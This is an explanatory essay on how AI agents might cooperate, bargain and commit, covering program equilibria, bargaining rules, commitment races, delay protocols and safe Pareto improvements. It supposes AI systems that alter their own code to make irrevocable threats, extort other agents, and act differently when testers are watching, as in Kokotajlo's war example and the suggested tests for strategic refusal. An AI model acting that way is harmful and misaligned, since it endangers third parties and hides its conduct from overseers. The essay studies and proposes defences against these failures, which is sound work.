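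Whether agents find the better equilibrium depends on how they learn. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to account for how their proposals would affect other agents' decisions to accept. These agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They still cooperated when each had to estimate the other's policy from experience, though their behaviour fluctuated more at first. Agents that learned independently, without this training, ended up defecting.

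The procedure also helped in a game where no single round could benefit both players. In each round, one player could gain 2 while the other lost 1, and every other outcome gave both players 0. When the agents could commit to plans covering several rounds, they learned to take turns, which earns each player an average of half a point per round.

In a game with up to ten players who could contribute to a common fund, the agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time. One refusal releases everybody, so no player can refuse and still benefit from the others' commitments, but a single faulty or hostile player can block the agreement. Training for this game penalized proposals that would leave any player worse off than having no agreement, so the agents weren't guided by self-interest alone. The procedure also needs something to enforce the plan once everyone has accepted it, which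 the game itself did in these experiments.

### When similarity misleads

Without enforcement, an agent that cooperates with similar agents is vulnerable to imitators. Suppose 20% of the partners that look like Ann's program are imitators that always defect, and the rest cooperate. Her program averages 2.4, still much better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the imitators average 4.2 against the same mix of partners. Ann may therefore notice the problem sooner if she compares her program's average with those of partners that look the same, instead of watching only her own. If imitators spread because they score well, her average will fall below 1 once they make up more than two thirds of her partners.

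Labels that anyone can copy are open to this kind of imitation. In what biologists call the "green beard effect", a gene gives its carriers a visible trait, such as a green beard, and makes them help others who have it. The gene can spread if only its carriers can grow the beard. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that if players can choose their labels and policies separately, always defecting is the only equilibrium. Simulated populations sometimes sustain some cooperation anyway, because new cooperative labels emerge as defectors take over the old ones.

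A signal that measures the policies themselves is harder to fake, but an agent may still gain by faking it. Suppose a program that always defects can pass for a copy of Ben's policy with probability f. If Ben's policy cooperates only with copies of itself, the defector earns 1 + 4f on average. If f is above one half, this is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

An agent can also cooperate too readily even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The networks that learned to distinguish copies of themselves from random networks were not trained against opponents that were neither. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that such training may produce policies that cooperate with opponents too different from themselves.

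A tester can look for this by pairing an agent with altered copies of itself that defect slightly more often. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that starts from full cooperation has to reduce its cooperation by at least two percentage points for every three-point drop in the altered copy's cooperation. Otherwise, the altered copy scores more than an unaltered one.

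## Choosing among many stable agreements

Programs that read each other can make many agreements stable, not just mutual cooperation. Once Ann and Ben can bind themselves to an agreement, they still have to choose one, and they may prefer different ones.

### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

A player's security level is the most it can get when everyone else tries to hold its payoff down. It is 3 in the stag hunt, 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player facing certain defection can defect too, and 1 in Chicken, where a player can swerve.

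Tennenholtz (2004) proved in *Program Equilibrium* that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, as long as each player gets at least its security level. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

The proof extends CopyBot. All the players submit the same text, which contains a plan and a punishment for each player.

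```
PlanBot(other programs):
    if one player's program differs from mine:
        play my part in holding that player to its security level
    else:
        play my part in the plan
```

If everyone submits PlanBot, they carry out the plan. A player that submits anything else gets at most its security level, and the plan gives it at least that much, so it has no reason to switch.

The plan can be unfair or inefficient and still be an equilibrium. Suppose it tells Ann to cooperate always and Ben to cooperate 40% of the time. Ann gets 1.2 and Ben gets 4.2, but any other program would get Ann at most 1, so she does best by following the plan. An inefficient equilibrium is one where the plan tells both to cooperate only a tenth of the time, and they get 1.29 each.

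The same is true of Alice's button, which costs her $500 to press and destroys Bob's $10,000. Bob can't push her below the $10,000 she already has, and she can push him to nothing. Every payment from $0 to $10,000 can therefore occur in an equilibrium of the program game. In one equilibrium, Bob's program never pays and Alice's never presses the button. In another, Bob's program pays $9,000 because Alice's would press the button if his were any different. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect one over the other.

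Tennenholtz's result leaves out agreements that need a shared coin toss. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players each fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get nothing. When they randomise separately, the best equal result is 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If one coin toss decided who fights, they would average 5 each.

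Kalai and colleagues prove that players in any two-player game can reach such outcomes too, using voluntary conditional commitments. The players don't need to trust anyone to toss the coin. Each can seal a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, under a contract that lets Ann fight if the numbers match and Ben fight if they differ. Either player can guarantee even odds by picking its number at random. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, provided the agreement gives nobody a reason to misreport that information.

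Ruling out wasteful agreements would shorten the list. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), a preliminary paper, reports a proof that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But this wouldn't protect Bob, because every payment from $0 to $10,000 moves money without destroying any and is therefore efficient.

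### Conventions, talk and focal points

Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts. A sale goes through only if both sign the same contract. They would rarely pick the same one without talking first, but they probably would after a conversation, even a non-binding one.

Oesterheld made a similar point to Filan, adding that game theory has no good model of "talking it out". He is fairly optimistic about symmetric games, where the best equal outcome stands out. He worries more about asymmetric games, where each player favours a different equilibrium. He also notes that new ways to cooperate often create more equilibria to choose from. People have conventions that survived because they worked, such as driving on the right, but AI systems that meet for the first time may have no such history.

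Players who can't communicate can look for what Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described informal experiments. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to, and 36 said heads. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York, a majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

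He also tried a version with a conflict of interest. Matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reversed the payoffs. Of the 22 players who would earn more from heads, 16 chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who would earn more from tails. Random pairs with one player from each group would match about 58% of the time, compared with 76% in the version without a conflict.

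Later evidence, however, suggests that people coordinate less well when they prefer different outcomes. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between the labels X and Y. When a match on either label paid both players $5, their choices implied a 64% chance of matching. When a match paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, with each label favouring a different player, the chance fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most players picked the label that gave the extra ten cents to their partner, so they often failed to match. When the gap was a dollar or more, most picked the label that favoured themselves, and the chance of matching was still below half.

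The players could avoid this by agreeing to play whichever equilibrium is best overall, but only if they agree on what "best" means. Even then, they would have to find it, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that finding an optimal equilibrium is NP-hard in two-player games, so no known method is fast in every case.

### When a hundred messages don't help

Coordinating by talking also requires the messages to get through. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, two players exchange many confirmations and still fail to coordinate. The same failure can occur in the stag hunt.

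Suppose there is a stag in the forest half the time, and only Ann can see whether there is. Without a stag, anyone who hunts one gets 0, while hunting hare still yields 3. If there is a stag, Ann's computer automatically emails Ben's, Ben's replies to confirm, Ann's confirms that reply, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Ann and Ben each see how many messages their own computer sent, then choose what to hunt.

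In the only equilibrium, both always hunt hare:

1. If there is no stag, Ann hunts hare.
2. If Ben has received nothing, it is 100 times likelier that there is no stag than that Ann's first email got lost. He hunts hare.
3. If Ann's first email has had no reply, either it got lost or Ben's confirmation did. The first possibility is slightly likelier, and in that case Ben hunts hare. Ann needs a 75% chance that he will hunt stag, and she has less than 50%, so she hunts hare.
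4. Ben is in the same position if his first confirmation has had no reply, and the argument carries on through every later message.

After a long exchange, both players know that there is a stag, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. But they lack common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels. Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that players would behave like this after 17 messages. The argument requires both players to follow a long chain of reasoning and trust each other to do the same.

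The confirmations cause the problem. If Ann's computer sent one email and Ben's never replied, Ben could hunt stag whenever the email arrived. Ann would be 99% sure that it had arrived, so she would hunt stag too. Agents that have to coordinate over an unreliable channel should therefore decide in advance which message is the last. The problem doesn't arise in a program game, because each program always receives the other's text before it moves.

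### Two fair ways to share 100 hours

Even perfect communication doesn't help players who disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide 100 hours on a shared computer. Each hour is worth 1 to whoever uses it, but Ben has only 60 hours of work to do. If they don't agree, neither gets any time.

Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, is 50 hours each.

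Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, under which each player gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Ann could hope for 100 hours and Ben for 60. Giving each of them 62.5% of that maximum uses up all the time, with 62.5 hours for Ann and 37.5 for Ben.

Nash's rule rests on the principle that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the result. If Ben had work for all 100 hours, both rules would give 50 each. His limit of 60 rules out only divisions that give him more than 60, so a supporter of Nash's rule sees no reason for the limit to reduce his share.

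Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's rule can leave a player worse off when his options improve. Suppose Ann and Ben can agree on 100 for Ann and 0 for Ben, 75 each, 0 for Ann and 100 for Ben, or any lottery among these. Nash's rule picks 75 each. Now add an agreement that gives Ann 100 and Ben 70. Whatever Ann gets, Ben can now get at least as much as before, but Nash's rule picks the new agreement, so his payoff falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each about 77.

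Both principles sound reasonable, but no rule can satisfy them both if it must also be efficient, treat the players equally and give the same result whatever units each player's payoffs are measured in. If Ann and Ben each insist on the rule that favours them, she demands 62.5 hours and he demands 50. Their demands total 112.5 hours, which is more than they have to divide, so both get nothing.

### Rules that resist threats

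Both rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so a player can get more by making disagreement worse for the other. If Ann could make Ben lose 20 when they fail to agree, Nash's rule would give her 60 hours and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 66.7.

In Ray and Vohra's (2024) theory, a group of players can threaten to break away. What the group could get by doing so sets a minimum for the agreement but, unlike the disagreement point, isn't subtracted from the players' payoffs.

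The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looks for a rule that depends less on threats. It starts from the CoCo value, which rests on a contest where each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. For Alice's button, the CoCo value has Bob paying $4,750, the same as Nash's theory of bargaining with threats. The post suggests measuring gains from a correlated equilibrium instead, in which each player follows a private signal and none gains by ignoring it, but a game can have many of these. A later post in the series proposes the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players who can pay each other, it works like this:

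1. A coin toss decides who goes first.
2. The first player chooses a move, and pays the second just enough to respond in the way that maximises their total instead of the second player's own payoff.
3. The second player offers the first the same amount in return for following the plan with the highest total of all, and keeps the rest.
4. Each player's value is its average over the two orders.

Suppose Alice goes first. If she leaves the button alone, the total is $20,000. Bob can secure $10,000 by himself, which leaves $10,000 for her. If she presses it, the total is $9,500 and Bob can secure nothing, which leaves her $9,500. Pressing the button lowers what she must leave Bob, but it lowers the total by more. She also gets $10,000 if Bob goes first, so he pays her nothing.

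If Ann went first, she would take all 100 hours of computer time. If Ben went first, he would take 60 and leave her 40. The average of these two outcomes is 70 hours for Ann and 30 for Ben. The threat doesn't change this, because Ann couldn't have taken more than 100 hours even without it.

| Rule | Ann and Ben's hours without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 |
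| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62.5 and 37.5 | 66.7 and 33.3 |
| ROSE | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |

Ben may not want this protection. He gets more under either of the other rules, even when Ann threatens him.

The ROSE value also assumes that the player who goes first can commit to a move but not to a rule. Suppose Alice rewires the button to go off automatically unless Bob pays $9,000. If she goes first, his best response is to pay, which leaves him $1,000 and her $19,000. If he goes first, each gets $10,000. On average, he pays her $4,500. As her demand approaches everything he owns, the average payment approaches $5,000, which is more than he pays under Nash's theory. Threatening greater harm doesn't raise it any further, so the ROSE value still gives her no reason to build a more destructive button. The later post acknowledges this weakness, and in the comments its author describes a newer candidate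 that provably avoids it but still needs a lot of work. The weakness matters a great deal in program games, because every program is a rule of this kind.

Without money, a game can have several ROSE points, so the players must choose one. The author suggests bargaining again over which one to use, since each round should leave less to argue about. A commenter replied that one obstinate player could still threaten to wreck the whole deal over the last small disagreement.

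More fundamentally, the ROSE value helps only if both players adopt it. Under the folk theorem, an agreement to pay Alice $9,000 is as stable as one to pay her nothing. If Alice expects Bob to give in, she has no reason to adopt a rule that gives her less.

### How a selection failure shows

Players who are each consistent, fair by their own rules and willing to deal can still fail to reach a deal if they don't settle on the same agreement. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that agents may each play their part in a different equilibrium, the one that suits them slightly better, and together produce a result that is neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone.

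Testing each agent against a copy of itself won't reveal the problem, because two agents that follow Nash's rule always agree on how to divide the computer time, and so do two that follow the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The tester has to pair different agents and then make them swap places. With the Kalai–Smorodinsky agent in Ann's position and the Nash agent in Ben's, the demands add up to 112.5 hours, so there is no deal. After the swap, the Nash agent asks for 50 hours and the other for 37.5, so they reach a deal with 12.5 hours unused. If the talks fail in both arrangements, at least one agent is probably choosing whichever rule favours it.

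People can run the same check in a negotiation by asking each side what it would accept in the other's position. They can also choose a rule before they know who will have the stronger position, when neither side has a reason to favour a particular rule. If it is too late for that, the randomised rule for unfair offers still lets most deals go through. Ben can accept Ann's demand for 62.5 hours with a probability just under 80%, so that she expects slightly less than the 50 he thinks fair. He can't do this if he has already bound himself to insist on 50.

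## Avoiding clashes between early commitments

Ben can't back down if he has already bound himself to insist on 50 hours, but he may have had a good reason to do it. If Ann learns of his commitment before making her own, her best reply is to take what he leaves her. Ann has the same reason to commit first. This is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. If Ann and Ben both hurry, they can lock in demands that add up to more than there is to share.

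### Why both sides hurry

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the race among agents that judge every action purely by its expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. He also calls them cowards, because they give in to credible threats without caring how the threat came about. If Ann and Ben are both like this and have 100 to divide, the race develops as follows:

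1. Ann learns that Ben has bound himself to take 60 and leave her 40. Refusing would get her nothing, so she accepts 40.
2. Ben can foresee this, so he gains by committing before she does.
3. Ann could have protected herself by committing before she learned about his demand.
4. Each therefore wants to commit while still knowing little about the other.

Here too, the order in which the agents learn things matters, not when they commit. So even thinking carefully about Ben is risky for Ann, because she may discover a commitment that she will then want to give in to.

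The agents therefore have a reason to make their most lasting decisions when they know least. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a pot of money grow or to end the game by taking most of it. Both do better if the pot grows for a long time, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing a little earlier than the rest. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat.

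### Clashes over 100

The simplest model has one round. Each player either waits or commits to taking 60, without knowing what the other has done. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben waits | Ben commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Ann commits** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one player commits and the other waits, but strangers may have no way of knowing which of them should commit. In the mixed equilibrium, each commits with probability p. Ann then expects 60(1 − p) from committing and 40p + 50(1 − p) from waiting. These are equal when p is 0.2, so both commit, and their demands clash, 4% of the time.

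| A committed player takes | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Each player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |

Greedier demands cause more clashes because they leave the other player with less to lose. When Ben demands 90, Ann gets only 10 by giving in, so she risks little by committing too.

In the model, the size of the demand is fixed and a clash destroys only the 100. If each player also lost 50 in a clash, they would commit less often. With a demand of 90, each would commit with probability 0.4, they would clash 16% of the time, and each would average 34 instead of 18.

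That improvement also depends on each player correctly estimating how often the other commits. Suppose instead that a clash carries no extra penalty, the demand is 90, and each player thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will commit. Each expects 45 from committing and 30 from waiting, so both commit and a clash is certain.

The model also leaves out learning, so its players gain nothing by waiting. Real agents may commit before they understand what they are dividing or what the other side considers fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war because each has committed to punishing demands that the other thinks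 reasonable, even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

### Commitments that might not hold

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem, in which a player can sometimes back down. In a model that Vincent Crawford published in 1982, two players make demands at the same time, and each then privately learns what backing down would cost it. If the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to back down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that the players may fail to agree, and that when a high cost is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

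Weak commitments make the risk of a clash unavoidable, as the division game shows. Suppose an attempt to commit to 60 holds with probability q, and otherwise the player can back down without penalty. If neither attempt holds, they split the 100 evenly. If Ben is trying to commit, Ann should try too whenever q is below 0.2, because both attempts will rarely hold at once. Below that threshold, both players always try, and when q is 0.1, they clash 1% of the time. If the demand is 90, they always try whenever q is below 0.8, and when q is 0.75, they clash 56% of the time.

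Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) considered players who must pay a fee to attempt a commitment. A small fee may not deter them. In the example with a demand of 90 and q = 0.75, Ann gains about 1.9 on average by attempting a commitment when Ben does too, so a fee of 1 wouldn't stop either of them.

In Dutta's later model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the strength of a commitment depends on the demands. A modest demand weakens the other side's commitment by making it easier to back down, while a demand that leaves the other side almost nothing strengthens it. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. This is more encouraging than Kokotajlo's story, but Dutta's bargainers know each other's situation and can still concede if they accept a penalty. Two programs that have irrevocably altered their own code before meeting may have neither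 advantage.

### Would capable agents see the trap?

Yudkowsky thinks races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to anyone who appears committed. Under his randomised rule for unfair offers, Ann accepts a demand for 60 with probability just under 5/6 and a demand for 90 with probability just under 5/9, so Ben gains nothing by committing first. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find policies like this, which don't reward an opponent for moving early or thinking one step further. He has acknowledged that he was describing properties a solution should have and couldn't derive a solution from first principles.

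The researcher Martín Soto replies that Ben can use the same method against Ann, by committing to punish her in proportion to how far her idea of fairness is from his. This would give her a reason to adopt his. Ann then has to decide whether to influence Ben's incentives or respond to the ones he has set. The right choice depends on which of them will adapt, and they may have different expectations about that.

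The dispute continues over updateless agents, which choose the policy that looks best before they learn anything and keep to it. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent never has to avoid information, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but points out that the earlier self had only its initial beliefs with which to decide which facts the agent should respond to. In the division game with a demand of 90, an agent will commit if it initially thinks there is less than an 80% chance that the other will. Two agents with such beliefs will clash, even if each later learns exactly what the other has done. As DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, conditional commitments can stop an agent from overlooking basic contingencies, but each side still has a reason not to adapt to the other.

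Greater intelligence might not prevent these clashes. Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also to take a little more than their share.

Kokotajlo answers the claim that capable agents wouldn't be so stupid by arguing that the race to commit puts pressure on them before they are fully capable. To the objection that costly fights are rare among people today, he replies that software could make devastating commitments more easily than people can, and that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is big. He has since said that he expects agents worthy of being called rational to handle it well, but isn't confident that the AI systems people build will be like that.

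Yudkowsky's argument gives little reassurance about agents that have already committed because they guessed wrong, and those are the agents that cause clashes.

### An easy solution and its flaw

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents have no need to rush. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent's main deadline is the moment it simulates the other side and reads the other side's commitment. Until then, it can think as long as it likes about what would be fair. It should then commit before looking at what the other has done.

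Two agents that follow this advice may still make demands that overlap slightly, so the post adds graded punishments. In its example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything above 49% that the other receives, then another half point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so an overlap of two points destroys six points of the pie instead of all of it. By the same formula, if each demanded 60%, each would keep 20%.

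The extra punishment for falling short is meant to deter gamblers. Without it, someone could demand 70% in the hope that the other side had asked for only 30%. If the guess was wrong, the gambler would still get 49%, the same as for a more modest demand.

A day after posting, the author had become less certain and put the chance that the solution works at 75%. The main worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately before committing. Three days later, the author reported a more serious flaw. Ann could add an exception to her policy and give in to any opponent that made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside for her, because she gets something from such opponents and the exception can't have encouraged them if they didn't know about it. But if agents reason this way, an opponent that blindly commits to a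 huge demand wins after all, and the race may start again.

Refusing such opponents would discourage them only if they could anticipate the refusal. The author thought even a simpler mind might be able to do this, since a complex agent's decisions may be built from simple rules that others can imagine. The author still thought graded punishments could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

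Making clashes less harmful, as safe Pareto improvements do, can encourage agents to commit. In the division game with a demand of 60, suppose a clash left each player with 20 instead of nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each would commit a third of the time instead of a fifth, and each player's average payoff would fall from 48 to about 46.7.

### A delay before commitments bind

If two agents commit within a second of each other, neither may know about the other's commitment until it is too late. *Boomerang*, a proposed protocol, deals with this by giving both time to reconsider. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, which records the order. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can cancel it before then. The agent that published second can base its decision to cancel on the first agent's decision, but not the other way round.

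The worked example is a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 10 and the second loses 20. The delay is one minute.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Ann publishes a commitment to go straight |
| 0:02 | Ben hasn't seen it yet and publishes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Ben submits a sealed decision to cancel his commitment if Ann keeps hers |
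| 0:55 | Ann submits a sealed decision to keep hers |
| 1:01 and 1:02 | The two delays end |
| 1:04 | Ben reveals his decision |
| 1:07 | Ann reveals hers, which cancels Ben's commitment, so he swerves |

The decisions are sealed because agents that could prove early that they wouldn't cancel would start a new race to prove it first. Each agent submits a coded fingerprint of its decision, which conceals the decision but lets everyone check later that it hasn't changed. Anyone who learns a decision early can also cancel that commitment, so an agent that tells its opponent puts its own commitment at risk.

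A further rule allows bargaining. At 0:37, Ben might offer to stop his car, declare Ann the tougher driver and pay her 1 if she cancels her commitment. He would then lose 1 instead of 20, and she would gain 11 instead of 10. Without this rule, she couldn't risk accepting, because his offer becomes binding after her deadline. With it, he can let her decision depend on whether he goes through with the offer.

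The protocol prevents the clash but still rewards the faster agent. In the division game, if both players always commit to taking 90 and each is equally likely to be first, they average 50, much better than the 18 they get in the mixed equilibrium. But if Ann always has the quicker connection, she gets 90 every time.

Ann must also have a reason to use the system instead of binding herself elsewhere. The protocol's author considers this the hardest part of the proposal. The system would have to require fewer resources or be more credible than the alternatives, probably because everyone else was already using it. A commenter objected that whoever moves first would prefer a commitment that can't be revoked. Another replied that the first mover loses nothing by using the protocol, because her decision becomes final before her opponent's.

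*Boomerang* has other known weaknesses. Ben could announce his decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal it for him, which would make it credible too early. He could also refuse to back down when he publishes second, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Anonymity would prevent this but also stop honest agents from building good reputations. The system records when agents publish commitments, not when they chose their policies. If Ben has already changed his code so that he never cancels, and Ann can predict this, he may win even though she published first.

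### Commitments with exceptions

In a simple game, Ben could avoid the clash without a delay by committing to take 60 unless Ann has committed first. *Boomerang* notes that this works only if he knows in advance which commitments would conflict with his. In a negotiation with many parties and complicated terms, he may not know this. He and Ann also need to agree on who committed first.

Ben may need a long time to think of all the right exceptions, as Kokotajlo has pointed out, and a race to commit discourages such long thought. While he is thinking, he may also realise that a certain type of opponent will threaten him whatever he does. If he then adds an exception for that type too, he has given in.

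Agents can commit to a procedure instead of a demand. Ann and Ben could each promise to agree on a description of the situation when they meet and then apply a bargaining rule such as Nash's. This lets them use what they learn before they meet, but they still need to have chosen compatible rules.

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a way to correct commitments that an agent made in ignorance. When the agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its initial beliefs to include that possibility and reconsiders its commitment in light of them. Suppose Ann committed to Nash's rule without knowing that any other rule existed. When she hears of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, she asks what she would have committed to if she had known that some agents might use it. She doesn't give in just because Ben uses it. For this to work, she has to separate the discovery that something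 is possible from the evidence that it is true. If she can't, Ben could influence her by choosing which possibilities to tell her about.

### Refusing to reward blind commitments

If enough agents refuse committed demands, committing early is no longer worthwhile. Suppose every agent Ben meets will split 100 evenly with him if he waits. If he commits to demanding more, some refuse and leave him with nothing, while the rest give in. Committing to 60 is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in six refuse. Committing to 90 is worthwhile if fewer than four in nine refuse, so it takes more refusers to deter a larger demand.

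But Ben responds to the number of refusers he expects, which may differ from the actual number. If he commits without looking, a refusal he didn't foresee can't deter him, and both sides lose. Refusal therefore works best as a well-known norm that an agent will have heard of before it considers any particular opponent. The norm also has to make clear what counts as a fair demand, or two agents may each punish the other for breaking it.

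Ann could also refuse to look at Ben's commitments. In Chicken, if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel, because the other can't see it. But if only Ann is blindfolded and Ben can see it, her blindfold works as a commitment, because he knows nothing he does will make her swerve.

Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could also postpone the problem by not thinking in detail about what hostile opponents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. This is also a commitment, but a cautious one, because it fixes the order in which the agent learns things and leaves its demands open.

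### How a race shows

Haste is the easiest sign to notice. A salesperson who offers a price only if the customer agrees immediately is trying to get an answer before the customer can compare offers. Some deadlines are real, so it helps to ask what would change if the decision came a day later. If the only difference is that each side would know more about the other, they are probably racing to commit first.

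An agent in a race may also refuse information that would normally be useful and takes no effort to get, such as the other side's proposal or program. This can also be innocent, as in a sealed auction, where the rules keep every bidder from seeing the others' bids. It is more suspicious when an agent won't read the other side's commitments but makes sure the other side can read its own.

The third sign is an irrevocable demand from an agent that could easily have kept the option to revise it. People make binding contracts so that others can rely on them, usually after both sides have seen the terms. In a race, the agent binds itself before seeing the other side's terms and may not yet know what it is giving up.

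A tester can look for all three signs in the division game by offering an agent a delay, a look at the other player's policy and the right to withdraw its demand, all without penalty. If the agent turns these down when the other player would find out, but accepts them when its choice is secret, its refusal is probably strategic. The tester should then pair it with a copy of itself. If it has learned to commit first and demand 90, both copies will get nothing.

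## Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

If two agents each insist on 90 out of 100, both get nothing, because a clash destroys everything they were bargaining over. They can arrange in advance for a failed negotiation to do less harm. This is hard to do without changing what each side gets when the negotiation succeeds, and a side that expected to lose by the arrangement would refuse it.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022).

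### A less harmful copy of the same game

In the main example, Ann and another player each send a delegate to play for them. Each delegate either demands a disputed resource or yields, and either raises an army or doesn't. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Demand, armed | Yield, armed | Demand, unarmed | Yield, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
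| **Yield, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Being armed is better whatever the other side does, so both delegates raise armies. That leaves the four cells in the top left corner, which form a game of Chicken. The delegates might reach any of these cells, including the war in which each side loses 3.

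Ann and Ben can instead give both delegates two new instructions. The delegates must not raise an army, and they must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war. The delegates then act on these payoffs:

| | Demand | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 (really 1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the armed game, so the delegates should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now clash without armies, and Ann and Ben get 1 each instead of −3. The payoffs in every other cell stay the same.

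The second instruction matters as much as the first because, if the delegates knew that an unarmed clash was worth 1, each would do better by demanding, whatever the other did. Both would always demand, and a player whose delegate would otherwise have won 2 would get only 1.

Ann and Ben don't have to agree on a fair division, or on how likely war was. This helps because each has a reason to exaggerate. In an ordinary settlement negotiation, Ann could claim that Ben's delegate would have yielded, so anything below 2 would be a loss for her. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), a summary of a talk by the computer scientist Nathaniel Sauerberg, such posturing can stop players from revealing what they expect. A safe Pareto improvement avoids the problem by matching every possible result with one at least as good for both.

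DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, state the definition for agents that submit programs. Let p be the players' original programs, f(p) the changed ones, and uᵢ the payoff of player i. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

**uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every player i and every p,**

and at least one player does strictly better for some p.

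The proof for the delegates needs assumptions about how they play. Two usual ones, given in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), are that players never use a strategy that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second could fail if the delegates rely on focal points, because relabeling the options can change which one stands out.

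Ann and Ben also need to know that the instructions are binding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain moves. Ben can see whether Ann's delegate has raised an army, but it is much harder for him to tell how much the delegate minds a harmless clash.

### Giving Alice something harmless to threaten

One player can sometimes limit the damage alone by adopting a surrogate goal. This is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent's principal values, and thwarting it does the principal no harm. It can be arbitrary, such as a strong dislike of being shot with a water gun. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses burning money as its example.

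Suppose Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys Bob's $10,000. Before he has any dealings with her, Bob hands his affairs to an AI agent, which he designs to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money exactly as it would treat the loss of his $10,000. If Alice wants $1,000 from Bob, she can now threaten to burn her money instead of pressing the button.

| What happens | Alice's change | Bob's change |
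|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| It refuses and she presses the button | −$500 | −$10,000 |
| It refuses and she burns $500 | −$500 | $0 |

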